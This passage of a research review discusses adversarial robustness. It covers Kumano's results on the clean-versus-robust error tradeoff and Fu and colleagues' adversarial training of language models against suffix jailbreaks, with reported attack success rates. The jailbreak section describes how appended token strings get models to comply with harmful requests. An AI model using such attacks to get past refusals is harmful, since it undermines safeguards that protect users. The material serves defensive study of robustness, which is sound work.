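Kumano also proves that the robust model can have a higher clean error, again even with unlimited data. For example, let the two features have means $1$ and $0.2$ and variances $1$ and $0.01$, and let the attacker move an input by up to $0.5$:

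| Best classifier for | Weights, up to scale | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | $(1,\,20)$ | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Attacked inputs | $(1,\,0.43)$ | 14% | 29% |

The ordinary classifier relies on the second feature, which is precise but easy for the attacker to reverse. This is the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described, in which no classifier is both accurate and robust. The conflict depends on the overlap between the classes. If the variances shrank towards zero while the means and the attack stayed fixed, both errors of the robust classifier would also go to zero. The noiseless linear model rules out this kind of conflict, so Kumano's theorem is not evidence for an effect of inductive bias.

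Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual nonlinearity on two-class photograph tasks and tested them on classes that did not appear in training:

| Accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The gains in robustness are large, but the loss of clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is less certain because it is no larger than the typical variation between the five runs.

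### Short attacks in training and long attacks in testing

Fu and colleagues tested the square-root rule on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse, and in a suffix jailbreak the attacker appends a string of tokens (words or parts of words) to the request. Fu and colleagues trained the models to refuse such prompts while still answering ordinary instructions well. The suffixes were 5 to 50 tokens long in training and 5 to 120 in testing, which gave 48 combinations of lengths for each model and attack method.

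Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rate of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. For the attack method used in training, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at more than 0.7 in all five models. Results were mixed for four other suffix methods, and none of their correlations was statistically significant on Llama-3-8B. Two of these methods almost always failed after adversarial training, which left little variation in their success rates to explain.

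The correlations support the advice to train on short suffixes, but they hardly test the square root. Any rule in which longer attacks do more harm and longer training suffixes give more protection would produce a positive correlation. Across the 48 combinations, $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ correlates at 0.96 with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so success rates that followed the plain ratio would look much the same. A better test would estimate both exponents and check whether the one for $M_{\text{train}}$ is twice the size of the one for $M_{\text{test}}$.

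There is even less support for the idea that language models become robust by the same mechanism as the linear model. The one-layer transformer becomes robust by responding less to everything in its prompt, which would make a language model useless. Adversarial training made the language models' ordinary answers worse, but a judge model still preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, in close to half or more of the comparisons. The language models' training objective separately rewarded good ordinary answers, which has no counterpart in the regression problem.

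The language models also became more robust to attacks that use no suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of one such attack from 89% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B. The success rate of another fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B, and longer training suffixes did not reduce it further. The models had probably become better at refusing harmful requests in general, which a theory about the number of altered examples does not describe.
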